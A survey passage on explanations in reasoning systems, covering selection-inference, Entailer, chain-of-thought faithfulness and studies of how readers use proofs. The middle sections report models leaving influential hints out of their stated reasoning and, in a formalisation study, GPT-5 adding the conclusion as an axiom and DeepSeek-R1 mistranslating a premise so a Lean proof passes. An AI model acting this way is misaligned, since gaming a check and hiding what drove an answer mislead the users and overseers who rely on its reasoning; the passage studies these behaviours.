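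Creswell and Shanahan call a chain connected if every premise is either in the context or an earlier conclusion, and valid if each conclusion also follows from its premises. The sentence numbers guarantee that the chain is connected, since a model that can output only numbers cannot make up a fact. The separation in steps 3 and 6 guarantees that the inference model works from the selected sentences, because it receives nothing else, and that the final answer comes from the last conclusion.

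The researchers tested this by deleting all the facts from true-or-false questions in the ProofWriter data, leaving only the rules. This removed information that a faithful chain of reasoning would need. A comparison model that wrote a proof and an answer in one pass still answered 61.2% correctly, against 65.4% with the facts, so its answers hardly depended on them. Selection-inference's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mainly because it usually replied that it did not know.

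When given science questions with the context from a different question, the comparison model still got 30% right, and selection-inference got 9.4%. On a harder set of science questions, whose contexts included irrelevant sentences, the comparison model used made-up facts in 60% of its proofs, while selection-inference used none.

Accuracy alone would not have shown these differences. Another model, which wrote the whole proof at once but used a halter and the same kind of search, scored 76.2% on the harder questions, slightly above selection-inference's 72.9%, but it made up facts in 40% of the problems.

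The design does not guarantee that each conclusion follows from its premises. If the selection model picks two unrelated sentences, the inference model may write nonsense. In Creswell and colleagues' earlier experiments, a model trained on the ProofWriter data to make single inferences was correct more than 99% of the time. At 99% accuracy, a chain of five independent steps would be free of mistakes about 95% of the time. But ProofWriter's sentences came from templates, and ordinary English is less regular.

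A chain also does not explain why the selection model picked its premises. In another example, the system is asked what colour Greg is, given that Greg and Brian are lions and Brian is white. It concludes that lions are often white and then that Greg is white. If the context also mentions a green lion, a reader can see from the chain that the system relied on Brian, and can object, but cannot see why it chose Brian over the green lion. Because the selection model receives the question, it could in effect settle on an answer first and then choose premises that lead to it. The chain would still accurately show which sentences produced the conclusion, but not that the system had chosen them to fit the answer.

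(The argument about Greg is also unsound in the sense used here, because one white lion does not entail that another lion is white. Creswell and colleagues regard such generalisations as an advantage over symbolic systems, which struggle to decide what is reasonable to conclude from a few cases.)

### Working backwards from an answer

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a backward chainer that needs no context. Its premises come from the language model, which has absorbed many facts about the world from its training text. Asked what a magnet will stick to, a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup or a paper plate, Entailer turns each option into a statement and tries to prove all four:

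1. The model writes several sets of premises that might entail the statement. For the belt buckle, one set is that a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic and that magnets stick to magnetic metals.
2. The same model scores each premise between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true, and scores the step for whether the premises entail the statement.
3. The program multiplies these scores and keeps the best set.
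4. The program repeats this for the premises themselves, down to at most three levels. It keeps a longer proof only if this raises the score.
5. The option with the highest-scoring proof becomes the answer.

In symbols, each statement N has a direct score d(N), which the model gives when asked whether N is true. If N has premises p1 to pk, and e is the score of the step, then

```
proof score    r(N) = s(p1) · … · s(pk) · e
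overall score  s(N) = the larger of d(N) and r(N)
```

The method is most useful when the model gives a statement a middling score but gives the premises high scores. Tafjord and colleagues use the example that a suit of armour conducts electricity. Suppose the direct score for this statement is 0.6. If the premises that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity score 0.95 and 0.98, and the inference from them scores 0.97, the proof score is the product of the three, about 0.90. Entailer keeps the proof because this is higher than the direct score. It would not expand the statement that Jupiter is the largest planet, because the direct score is already close to 1.

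Entailer's proofs end at sentences to which its own model gives a high score, with no source supporting them, whereas a Datalog proof tree ends at input facts that someone supplied. Tafjord and colleagues say that the model believes a sentence if it answers "yes" when asked whether the sentence is true, and they call a proof truthful if it reflects these beliefs.

Since Entailer starts from a possible answer and looks for premises to support it, its proofs resemble the reconstructed explanations of RIETO. However, Entailer chooses the answer with the best proof, so that proof is part of how the system reached its answer. Tafjord and colleagues also tried choosing the answer with the highest score, whether the score was direct or came from a proof. On two sets of science questions, this method picked an answer other than the one with the best proof in about 17% and 14% of cases, and the proof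 displayed was then no longer the reason for the choice. Combining the two kinds of score did not significantly improve accuracy. Proofs alone were right about 75% of the time on both sets, much like the direct answers.

The scores filter out some bad proofs but cannot guarantee that a step is valid. The model will write premises for almost any claim. An early version supported the claim that a rabbit has six legs by stating that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. A model that gave both sentences a high score would accept the argument.

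Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions for which the direct answer was right and the proof-based answer was wrong. False premises caused a third of these errors, and faulty reasoning caused almost half. The rest came from ambiguous or badly made questions. In one case, Entailer argued that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a fruit, so seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Both premises are reasonable, and most readers will see at once where the argument fails.

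Six people also rated 100 pairs of explanations for correct answers, one from Entailer and one from Macaw, a question-answering system that writes explanations as free text. They did not know that the explanations came from different systems. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of the pairs and Macaw's in 23%. The raters worked at the institute that built both systems, and the proofs were only one step deep. The test left out wrong answers, where a convincing explanation can do the most harm.

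A readable proof may help users correct the system, as TEIRESIAS helped experts correct MYCIN's rules. In a dialogue that Tafjord and colleagues invented to illustrate this, Entailer claims that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper is not magnetic. The program adds this sentence to the model's input and runs the model again. The correction makes the model more likely to stop relying on the false premise but does not guarantee it, whereas a truth maintenance system stops relying on a fact once it is withdrawn.

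### Chains of thought and hints they leave out

In these step-by-step systems, a program limits what each call to the model receives. In a chain of thought, by contrast, one model writes intermediate text and then the answer, and it receives the question and everything it has written so far as input. The answer may depend on the question, the intermediate text or both. Creswell and colleagues place the method somewhere between reasoning that produces the answer and reasoning written to justify it, because the text is often wrong even when the answer is right.

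*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that chains of thought can mislead readers about how a model reached its answer, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes solutions in which a model takes a blatantly illogical shortcut without disclosing it. To test whether models could recognise these errors, the researchers had each model classify the steps in its own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such an error, and the researchers took results like this as a sign that the strongest models know they are being illogical. But Claude also flagged 40 of the 56 other solutions, so its perfect score partly reflects a general tendency to flag solutions.

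Most of the evidence on whether a chain of thought discloses what influenced the model's answer comes from tests with hints. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint must have influenced it, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used this kind of test and, like several other studies, found that models frequently leave the hint out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) reports systematic underreporting of hints across over 9,000 test cases.

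Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small models and found, as usual, that when a hint changed the answer, the chain left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They argue that such a chain is not necessarily unfaithful, because a short text cannot include everything that affects a large network, and an incomplete chain may still describe part of what happened. They support this with several further tests, all on cases where the chain had seemed to leave out the hint.

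In one test, researchers replaced the model's whole chain of reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one.

In another, they had the model write many chains for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If c of n sampled chains mention it, the chance is

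1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For the professor hint and k = 16, this came close to 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. For two less conspicuous hints, one in the formatting of the examples and one in hidden-looking labels, it hardly rose at all.

Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign that the model reasons with the hint every time but only sometimes has room to mention it. But this measure can never fall as the number of chains, k, grows. If a model mentioned the hint at random in one chain out of eight, 16 chains would include at least one mention about 88% of the time. A user normally reads one chain, which would omit the hint seven times out of eight.

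Their causal test is stronger. It compares the probability of the hinted answer when the researchers change only the question or only the chain:

```
direct effect    =  P(hinted answer | question with hint, original chain)
                  − P(hinted answer | plain question,     original chain)

indirect effect  =  P(hinted answer | plain question, chain written under the hint)
                  − P(hinted answer | plain question, original chain)
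```

If the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original chain and 0.45 with the chain written under the hint, and the question itself contains no hint in either case, the indirect effect is 0.35. For the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero on every set of questions and for all three small models, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The hint therefore influenced the answer by changing the reasoning in the chain.

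This refutes the claim that chains which omit the hint are pure rationalisation, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why the model chose B. The hint works like an input fact, and the chain is like a proof tree with that leaf missing. The chain can therefore be a real part of the computation and still omit the premise that the reader would have rejected. If B is wrong, an argument for B that omits the hint has to rest on some other false premise or bad step, and a reader may spend a long time looking for it.

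The program that checked for mentions, another language model, was also unreliable. By the researchers' own count, it found only 31% of the mentions that people found. The researchers reran two of the tests on chains that did not contain the words of the hint, and their findings held.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies 12 reasoning models, which write a long thinking text before a separate answer for the user. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of these cases, the models acknowledged the hint in the thinking text but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they acknowledged it in neither. A user who read only the answer would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who could also read the thinking text.

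### Translating the question for a rule engine

Language models can also work with a rule engine instead of replacing it. The model turns English into facts and rules, the engine derives the conclusion, and the model or another program puts the proof back into English. Unlike a language model's own text, the derivation has recorded steps and explicit rules, and it can be checked independently. The model also removes the need for people to write every fact and rule by hand, which Creswell and colleagues name as the main weakness of symbolic systems. Several research systems work this way, including LINC, which passes the model's translation to a theorem prover, and Logic-LM, which passes it to various logic solvers.

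The guarantees apply only after the translation. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) investigated whether models exploit this gap. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025. For each problem, the model had to write the premises as axioms in Lean, the proof language used for the Datalog certificates, and then prove or refute the conclusion. Lean rejects invalid proofs but accepts any axiom the model writes, so a model that cannot prove the conclusion could add it as an axiom.

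In the one-pass design, each model wrote the axioms and the proof together, and could also answer that the conclusion was uncertain. Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the results. When the models were free to choose their answer, they chose "uncertain" for 27% to 43% of the problems, and their other answers were right 94% to 98% of the time.

The researchers then tried to provoke cheating by telling the models which answer to prove, asking for a proof of each statement in one run and of its opposite in another. In some runs they added that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof. On the larger set of problems, the models proved both a statement and its opposite in 3% to 5% of cases, mostly because the problem was faulty. Seven problems had contradictory premises, which can be used to prove any conclusion.

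A language model that served as judge rated the translation faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong answers it examined. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so either many of these problems were faulty or ambiguous, or the judge missed errors in the translation. Kim and colleagues found evidence of both. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge did not flag the error.

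The two-stage design was meant to keep the translation faithful. The model first wrote the axioms and the conclusion without a proof. In a second call, it was given these and told to supply the proof without changing them. This design instead lowered the share of definite answers that were correct to between 71% and 91%.

GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of its 909 runs, usually after an earlier proof attempt had failed. The judge classified 105 of these cases and found that in 59 the added axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can easily detect this by comparing the axioms from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage, where there is nothing to compare them with.

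Both habits appear in one problem. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof also needs a statement that the last summer Olympics were held in Tokyo.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the premise | the US won the most medals in Tokyo | the US won the most medals in the last Olympics |
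| Proof | adds the conclusion as an axiom | trivial, because the premise now states the conclusion |
| Reported answer | uncertain | true |
| Can comparing the stages reveal the error? | yes | no |

The expected answer is "true", so the model with the undetectable error is the one that scores a point. DeepSeek-R1 used this reading even though its thinking text included a statement that the reading would make the theorem trivial.

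Kim and colleagues tested only two models, and their design may have encouraged the invented axioms, because the second stage could not send a bad translation back. It is not known how often current models make such errors on real documents. But Lean cannot catch them for a reason that applies to any model and any rule engine, as it did to Datalog certificates. A Datalog programmer could at least compare the certified rules with the ones she wrote. Here the model wrote the axioms, so the user can compare them only with the original English.

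The user could still check the translation if the system displayed each axiom next to the sentence it came from. A MYCIN-style template would print DeepSeek-R1's axiom as "the United States won the most medals in the last Olympics", below a sentence about Tokyo. Letting the language model write this line would be risky, because it could repeat the original sentence and hide the difference.

### Putting the proof back into words

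The same risk arises at the other end, when the system explains its proof. Suppose the links are buses and f3 has been a typing error all along, so the engine derives reach(a,c) through b:

```
1   reach(a,b)   by R1   from link(a,b)
2   reach(a,c)   by R2   from step 1 and link(b,c)
```

A program with one template for each rule would print, "A bus runs from a to b, so a reaches b. A bus runs from b to c, so a reaches c." A language model might write, "Take the bus to b and change there for c." The model's version is better English and probably what the passenger wants to read, but it implies that the second bus leaves after the first one arrives, which is not in the proof. The engine made no mistake, but the paraphrase presents a conclusion drawn with the doubtful rule R2 as travel advice.

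A renderer that can print only recorded steps cannot add such a claim. The quality of its text is limited by its templates, as in MYCIN, and long proofs are tedious to read. A language model can shorten and reorder the proof for a particular reader, but someone then has to check the text against the record. A second language model used for this check can make the same kind of mistake as the judge who accepted "adores".

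Creswell and Shanahan's sentence numbers could be the basis for a compromise. A language model could choose which steps to present and in what order, but output only their numbers, and a program could print the recorded text for each. The model could then leave out a step but not invent one. The program could also detect omissions by checking that every premise in the printed chain has a source. If the model left out step 1, step 2 would fail this check because its first premise comes from step 1.

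## What readers gain from explanations: surveys and experiments, 1981–2026

A program can check whether an explanation matches the recorded steps, but only a study with people can show what readers gain from it. They may gain in four ways, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the passenger reads that a reaches c because one bus runs from a to b and another from b to c. She may like the explanation, accept the conclusion and set off, understand the explanation well enough to work out what happens when the bus from b stops running, or spot an error, such as that nobody has compared the departure times. Liking the explanation and accepting its conclusion don't help her if she ends up stranded at b.

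Lacave and Diez define explaining as presenting something so that the receiver understands it, learns from it and finds it satisfactory. Ratings are enough to show that readers are satisfied, but testing whether they understand requires questions with right and wrong answers. Most of the studies in this section used ratings.

### What doctors asked for

The MYCIN group expected explanations to win over doctors. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports what 146 physicians wanted from programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, taught by people who were developing such programs. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors who had not registered; 41% of those sent the questionnaire by post replied. Almost half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

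One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that a consultation program should or should not do. Answers could range from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

| A consultation program should | Average |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
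| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

The doctors surveyed ranked explanation first among 15 requirements for the program. They did not insist that the program always be right, which makes their demand for explanation more reasonable, because people who expect mistakes need a way to spot them. Lacave and Diez likewise argue that without explanations, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate to accept a right one.

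The doctors cared less about whether the program thought as they did. The questionnaire had no question about whether an explanation should describe the program's own reasoning, so a MYCIN trace, a justification from XPLAIN and an argument from RIETO could all count as explaining a decision. The doctors' answers therefore do not show whether they would favour reconstructed explanations.

People who sign up for a computing course are probably keener on computers than most doctors, and the registrants were more optimistic about how such programs would affect medicine. However, Teach and Shortliffe found no such differences between groups of physicians in what they demanded of the programs, so explanation's top ranking was probably not due to the enthusiasts alone.

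A larger problem is that people may not use what they ask for. MYCIN's users, for example, seldom used the option of adding a number to WHY. The survey is good evidence that doctors wanted explanations in 1980, but it did not test whether explanations would change or improve their decisions.

### Acceptance and warranted trust

By 1995, there was still little evidence that explanations affected whether people accepted an expert system's advice. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested this in a laboratory by having twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its steps, a justification for them and an account of the strategy behind them. These correspond roughly to Clancey's kinds of knowledge.

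The experiment looked at how explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. Lacave and Diez cite it as evidence that explanation is very important to the acceptance of expert systems. But a stronger belief is an improvement only if the conclusion is correct. To find out whether explanations help people decide, an experiment has to include wrong conclusions and count separately how often people accept them.

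Suppose an auditor reviews 100 conclusions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Accepts, of 80 correct | Accepts, of 20 wrong | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 90 | 74 |
| Revealing explanation | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 78 | 86 |

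A right decision means accepting a correct conclusion or rejecting a wrong one. If the experiment measures only acceptance, the persuasive explanation scores higher, with 90 acceptances. But the revealing explanation leads to more right decisions, because it makes the auditor suspicious of most of the wrong conclusions. Her trust is then warranted, meaning she trusts correct conclusions much more often than wrong ones.

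The auditor also makes more right decisions with the persuasive explanation than with no explanation, 74 instead of 62, but only because this system is usually right. Telling her that the system is right 80% of the time might have had the same effect. If the system were right only 20 times in 100, the same explanation would reduce her right decisions from 38 to 26, because she would accept 72 of the 80 wrong conclusions.

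Experiments with language models can also show whether explanations lead people to accept wrong answers, but the results may not apply to rule engines. Readers may well believe a fluent explanation just as readily whichever system produces it, but they have a better chance of finding the mistake in a proof. If the engine works properly and its conclusion is false, the proof must contain a false fact or a bad rule, which a reader who knows the subject can look for. A language model's explanation may leave out what actually led to the answer. A proof looks authoritative, though, and many readers may not check every line. Raters favoured Entailer's proofs over free text, but they saw only correct answers, so their ratings do not show whether proofs make readers more or less likely to accept wrong ones.

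A further difficulty is that different people look at different explanations. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, note that earlier research found that users' expertise affects which explanations they select and why they look for them. Suppose novices mostly open justifications and experts mostly open traces. People who read justifications might then accept more advice because they are novices, rather than because of what they read. Assigning explanations at random avoids this problem but doesn't show which ones people would choose for themselves. Arnold and colleagues also criticise the earlier research for using simulated systems, and Ye and Johnson's auditors worked with a simulation too.

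### Long simple proofs and short intricate ones

Measures of proof quality such as size and depth can be calculated without asking anyone. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) asked people which proofs they found easier to understand. They had written plug-ins that display several kinds of proof in Protégé, a popular ontology editor. Some proofs come from the reasoner ELK, either as ELK's own plug-in displays them or reduced to the smallest size. Others are produced by forgetting terms, using either LETHE or FAME.

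The plug-ins can also produce a more detailed proof by recording each inference LETHE makes when it forgets a term. The proof records these inferences faithfully, with some rewording, but LETHE makes them only to produce the explanation. The proof therefore does not describe how another reasoner originally reached the conclusion.

Ten people who often worked with description logics took part in individual online interviews. In each of five tasks, they generated two proofs of the same conclusion and compared them:

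| Conclusion | First proof | Second proof | First easier | Second easier | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sebaceous gland is a holocrine gland | detailed | forgetting, with LETHE | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| The same | forgetting, with LETHE | forgetting, with FAME | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Nothing can be a spicy ice cream | ELK | forgetting, with FAME, smallest size | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Analysing is a condition | ELK | ELK, smallest size | 0 | 10 | 0 |
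| The same | ELK, smallest size | detailed | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When asked which proof for the spicy ice cream had the easier steps, seven of the ten participants chose ELK's. Opinions differed on whether a long proof with simple steps is easier to understand than a short one with intricate steps. Some participants thought it is, while others thought so only up to a certain length, or thought that people would get used to the harder steps. Some disagreed completely, mainly because a short proof gives a better overview.

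The participants were unanimous only in the last two tasks, where the proof they preferred was shorter and had simpler statements and steps. They split when they had to choose between a shorter proof and a simpler one. No kind of proof was preferred in every task. The detailed proof got one vote out of ten in the gland task and all ten in the analysing task.

In the second task, participants reacted differently to a contradiction in the FAME proof between a statement about everything of a certain kind and a statement that something of another kind exists. Some found this easy to follow, but most of those who preferred the LETHE proof did so because it avoided the contradiction.

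Alrabbaa and colleagues also compared detailed proofs with LETHE's forgetting proofs for conclusions from a large collection of biomedical ontologies. The detailed proofs were on average 90% larger. By a calculated measure, their average step was 10% less complex, but their most complex step was 29% more complex. A reader who asks for more detail may therefore get many easy steps and one that is harder than any in the shorter proof, probably because the forgetting proof combines it into a larger step without showing it separately.

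The study had ten participants, all specialists, so it can show that preferences differ but not how common each preference is. It also measured only how easy the proofs seemed. The spicy ice cream example would have suited a test of understanding, because a class that can have no members usually means there is a mistake in the ontology. The interviewers could have asked participants which statement to change to fix the mistake, then compared how many readers of each proof chose one that worked.

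### How much of the proof to show

A long proof can also be shortened by leaving things out. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, did this for Consensus, a logic-based system that can conclude, for example, that a ship is fishing illegally. Its proofs may suit an engineer who is debugging the system, but they are too complex for the intelligence operators who have to act on its conclusions. The explanation program can simplify a proof in three ways:

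1. It drops trivial logical steps, such as repeating an input fact or joining two facts with "and".
2. It drops the rules and keeps only the premises and conclusions.
3. It drops background knowledge, such as the location of a port.

Blom and colleagues want readers to be able to reach the same conclusion from the simplified explanation. After the second simplification, the explanation of the bus route becomes "a reaches b, and a bus runs from b to c, so a reaches c", and readers have to supply R2 themselves. Most will do so without noticing, but R2 fails when the second bus leaves too early.

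To find out what readers prefer, the researchers recruited 123 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded 12 who wrote nonsense or took too little or too much time, leaving 111. Each participant saw six predictions about the weather or illegal activity at sea. Each prediction came with two explanations, shown side by side, one simpler and one more detailed. The versions that kept the rules showed them as footnotes. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they understood why the system had made the prediction, and whether the explanation was sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy.

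They generally gave the more detailed explanation higher ratings. Three comparisons showed no significant difference on any of the five questions:

- Restoring the trivial logical steps did not help, and 65% of the participants said that the longer version contained no additional information.
- Restoring only the background knowledge did not help either. In an explanation of a heatwave, it added that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25, which participants considered obvious.
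- When one version kept the rules and the other kept the background knowledge, opinions were divided. About 56% of the participants found the rules more helpful.

Participants said that the rules connected the facts. One wrote that an explanation of fog without the rules was "disjointed". Five people with a defence background, who saw only the maritime examples, had similar opinions. One of them found a footnote essential because the technical definition of illegal fishing does not require any fish, so the conclusion would have looked like a mistake without that rule.

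So readers wanted explanations to keep the rules, which they would also need to find a bad rule. But the study doesn't show that detailed explanations helped anyone find errors. Blom and colleagues did not compare the ratings with whether the predictions were correct, so we can't tell from their results whether readers would trust a detailed explanation less if the prediction were wrong. They acknowledge that they measured preferences, not usefulness for decisions.

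Showing the explanations side by side may also have favoured the longer ones, since readers could see exactly what the shorter ones left out. An operator who receives only the shorter explanation may not notice that it omits the rule about illegal fishing. The order of the explanations made no difference in a separate check with 35 people.

### Finding and repairing conflicting rules

Some errors are visible in the rules themselves. If two rules require opposite actions in the same situation, a program can prove that no system can obey both, and the proof shows the source of the conflict. *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (Feng, Marsso and Chechik, 2024) uses such proofs to explain problems in rules about how machines should treat people. Under one rule, a system that directs hospital patients must examine the state of a patient it meets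 if the patient is not stressed.

The program first proves that the rules conflict. It then checks the proof, removes the steps that the contradiction does not need, and highlights the clauses that the remaining steps used. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with people and robots on a number line. The requirements are as follows:

- Each person needs a robot at the opposite position, so that their two positions add up to zero.
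- Every robot must stand to the right of the rightmost person.
- The rightmost person stands to the right of zero.

Suppose she stands at 3. Her robot must then be at −3 but also to the right of 3, which is impossible. The proof needs only the requirement that all the robots are to the right of her, so the program does not highlight the clause that makes her the rightmost person.

Checking can shorten a proof considerably. It reduced one proof for Tabiat, a smartphone application for people with a chronic lung disease, from 963 steps to 93. But the highlighting is based on a single proof. If the rules also conflict for a second reason, a repair based on that proof may leave the second conflict in place, just as deleting f3 leaves the route through b.

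The researchers tried the method with an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and a medical doctor. The participants worked through eight sets of rules, including rules for a care robot and for a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention. In each session they had all the rules, a list of the problems and the explanations. They repaired the problems by adding, editing, merging or removing rules, and the researchers recorded which parts of the explanations the participants used.

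The explanations usually narrowed a problem down to between two and four rules. For one conflict in the care robot's rules, the results table lists two out of 39 rules, although the text gives the size of the rule sets as 15 to 19. The table covers 14 explanations with 70 highlighted clauses, of which the five experts used 58. They used every highlighted clause in eight cases, but only one of four in a case about a redundant rule for Tabiat.

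This is better evidence about finding errors than a rating would be, because the participants had real faults to repair and none was a technical specialist. But the study had no comparison group with the rules and the list of problems but no highlighting. With only two conflicting rules to read, such a group might have done equally well. The study also did not measure the quality of the repaired rules, which matters because someone could resolve a conflict by deleting the rule that protected the patient.

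The participants were satisfied with the explanations and suggested that the program also recommend repairs. Such recommendations would save work, but they would bring back the problem of acceptance. An experiment would have to include some bad recommendations to show whether people reject them.

### Asking for every derivation of one shape

In the early 1990s, researchers claimed that drawing derivations as graphs would help people understand logic programs. Méndez and colleagues found that nobody had properly tested this with users of modern Datalog engines. They developed Nemo Explain Visualizer, a visual tracer for the Nemo engine, and reported in July 2026 how students fared with it.

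The tracer can draw a proof tree for one derived sentence, as other tools do. It also accepts a tree without any facts in it and looks for all the derivations that have this shape. For example, a user who wants to find every route of exactly two links can draw this tree:

```
reach(?,?)
   |  by R2
   +-- reach(?,?)
   |      |  by R1
   |      +-- link(?,?)
   |
   +-- link(?,?)
```

For the three links in the first example, Nemo fills in reach(a,c) at the top, reach(a,b) below it, and link(a,b) and link(b,c) at the ends. This is the second derivation of reach(a,c), so the user can see that the conclusion does not depend on f3.

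The query returns a table of facts at each node instead of a separate tree for each derivation. On the road with ten forks, this leaves much less to read, because a single tree with R1 at the bottom and 19 applications of R2 covers all 1,024 routes. If the user restricts the top of the tree to the route from start to end, no table has more than two rows. But the tables do not show at a glance which rows belong together. For example, the first link of the left branch goes only with the second link of that branch. The user also has to think of the right shape, and derivations of other shapes will not appear.

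Buttons above and below each node add or remove a rule, so the user can build the tree step by step. The tracer can also reduce the tree to a single rule, to show everything the rule has derived. This is useful for finding a bad rule. With the faulty rule R2\* and the three links, the table would cover six firings:

| Premises | Conclusion | |
|---|---|---|
| reach(a,b), link(a,b) | reach(a,a) | false |
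| reach(a,c), link(a,c) | reach(a,a) | false |
| reach(b,c), link(b,c) | reach(b,b) | false |
| reach(b,c), link(a,c) | reach(b,a) | false |
| reach(b,b), link(a,b) | reach(b,a) | false |
| reach(a,c), link(b,c) | reach(a,b) | true |

A proof tree for reach(b,a) would contain only one or two of these firings. From all six, the programmer can see that the rule is wrong almost every time, and that it goes wrong even when both premises are true. The tracer also shows how long rule applications took, which helps with rules that are correct but slow.

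### Fourteen students and a faulty program

The researchers had designed the tracer with and for experts, but tested it mainly with learners. They interviewed 14 students individually, for 77 minutes on average. Two rated themselves as experts in Nemo, and four had little or no experience overall. Each student received a faulty Datalog program without being told what it was for. The program was supposed to find the cheapest routes through a network of 10 points and 17 links, each with a cost.

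The students did seven tasks, always in the same order:

1. Correct the errors that stopped the program from running. For this task they had only Nemo's editor.
2. Study several proof trees to work out what the program does, and rename its predicates accordingly.
3. Use the tracer to find the cheapest routes, and routes with fewer links.
4. Find and correct the cause of a performance problem.
5. Change the tree-shape queries to find routes of a particular length.
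6. Find the cheapest routes in a network with 100 points.
7. Do the same with 500 points.

All the students completed every task within the two-hour limit. After each task, they rated how easy it had been on a scale from 1 to 7, and how easy they imagined it would have been without the tools. The average difference was at least 2.5 points for every task, and was largest for the third, at 3.57. For the two larger networks, it was 3.14 and 3.07. The students also rated the tools favourably on almost every other scale. One commented that the tracer did not scale very well but was "still much better than just using Nemo".

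These figures show that the students liked the tools, but they are weak evidence that the proof trees made the tasks easier, because nobody attempted the tasks without the tools. Méndez and colleagues treat the ratings only as subjective support. Even for the first task, which the students did without the tracer, the difference was at least 2.5 points. The largest difference for any task with the tracer was only about one point higher, so the students may have been rating the convenience of the whole system, or being polite about a tool whose developers were interviewing them.

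The results on understanding are mixed. Most students correctly answered interview questions, such as which actions would remove a restriction from a query, but that question tests understanding of the tracer rather than the program. The most experienced student worked out what the program was for during the first task, before using the tracer. The less experienced students understood its purpose only shortly before the third task, after hints from the interviewers. They had also studied proof trees by then, but the hints may have helped more.

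The same applies to finding errors. The students repaired a faulty program, which is more than most participants in these studies had to do. But the interviewers explained the syntax and how Datalog rules work when asked, and one student said it would have been much harder without guidance. Since everyone finished, completion counts cannot show who benefited from the tracer.

Méndez and colleagues recommend that future studies measure comprehension or grades, without an interviewer helping the students. Such a study could give half the students the tracer and the other half the same proof trees as plain text, then count how many in each group find the fault. It could also include some programs without a fault, to see whether students trust the output only when the program is correct.
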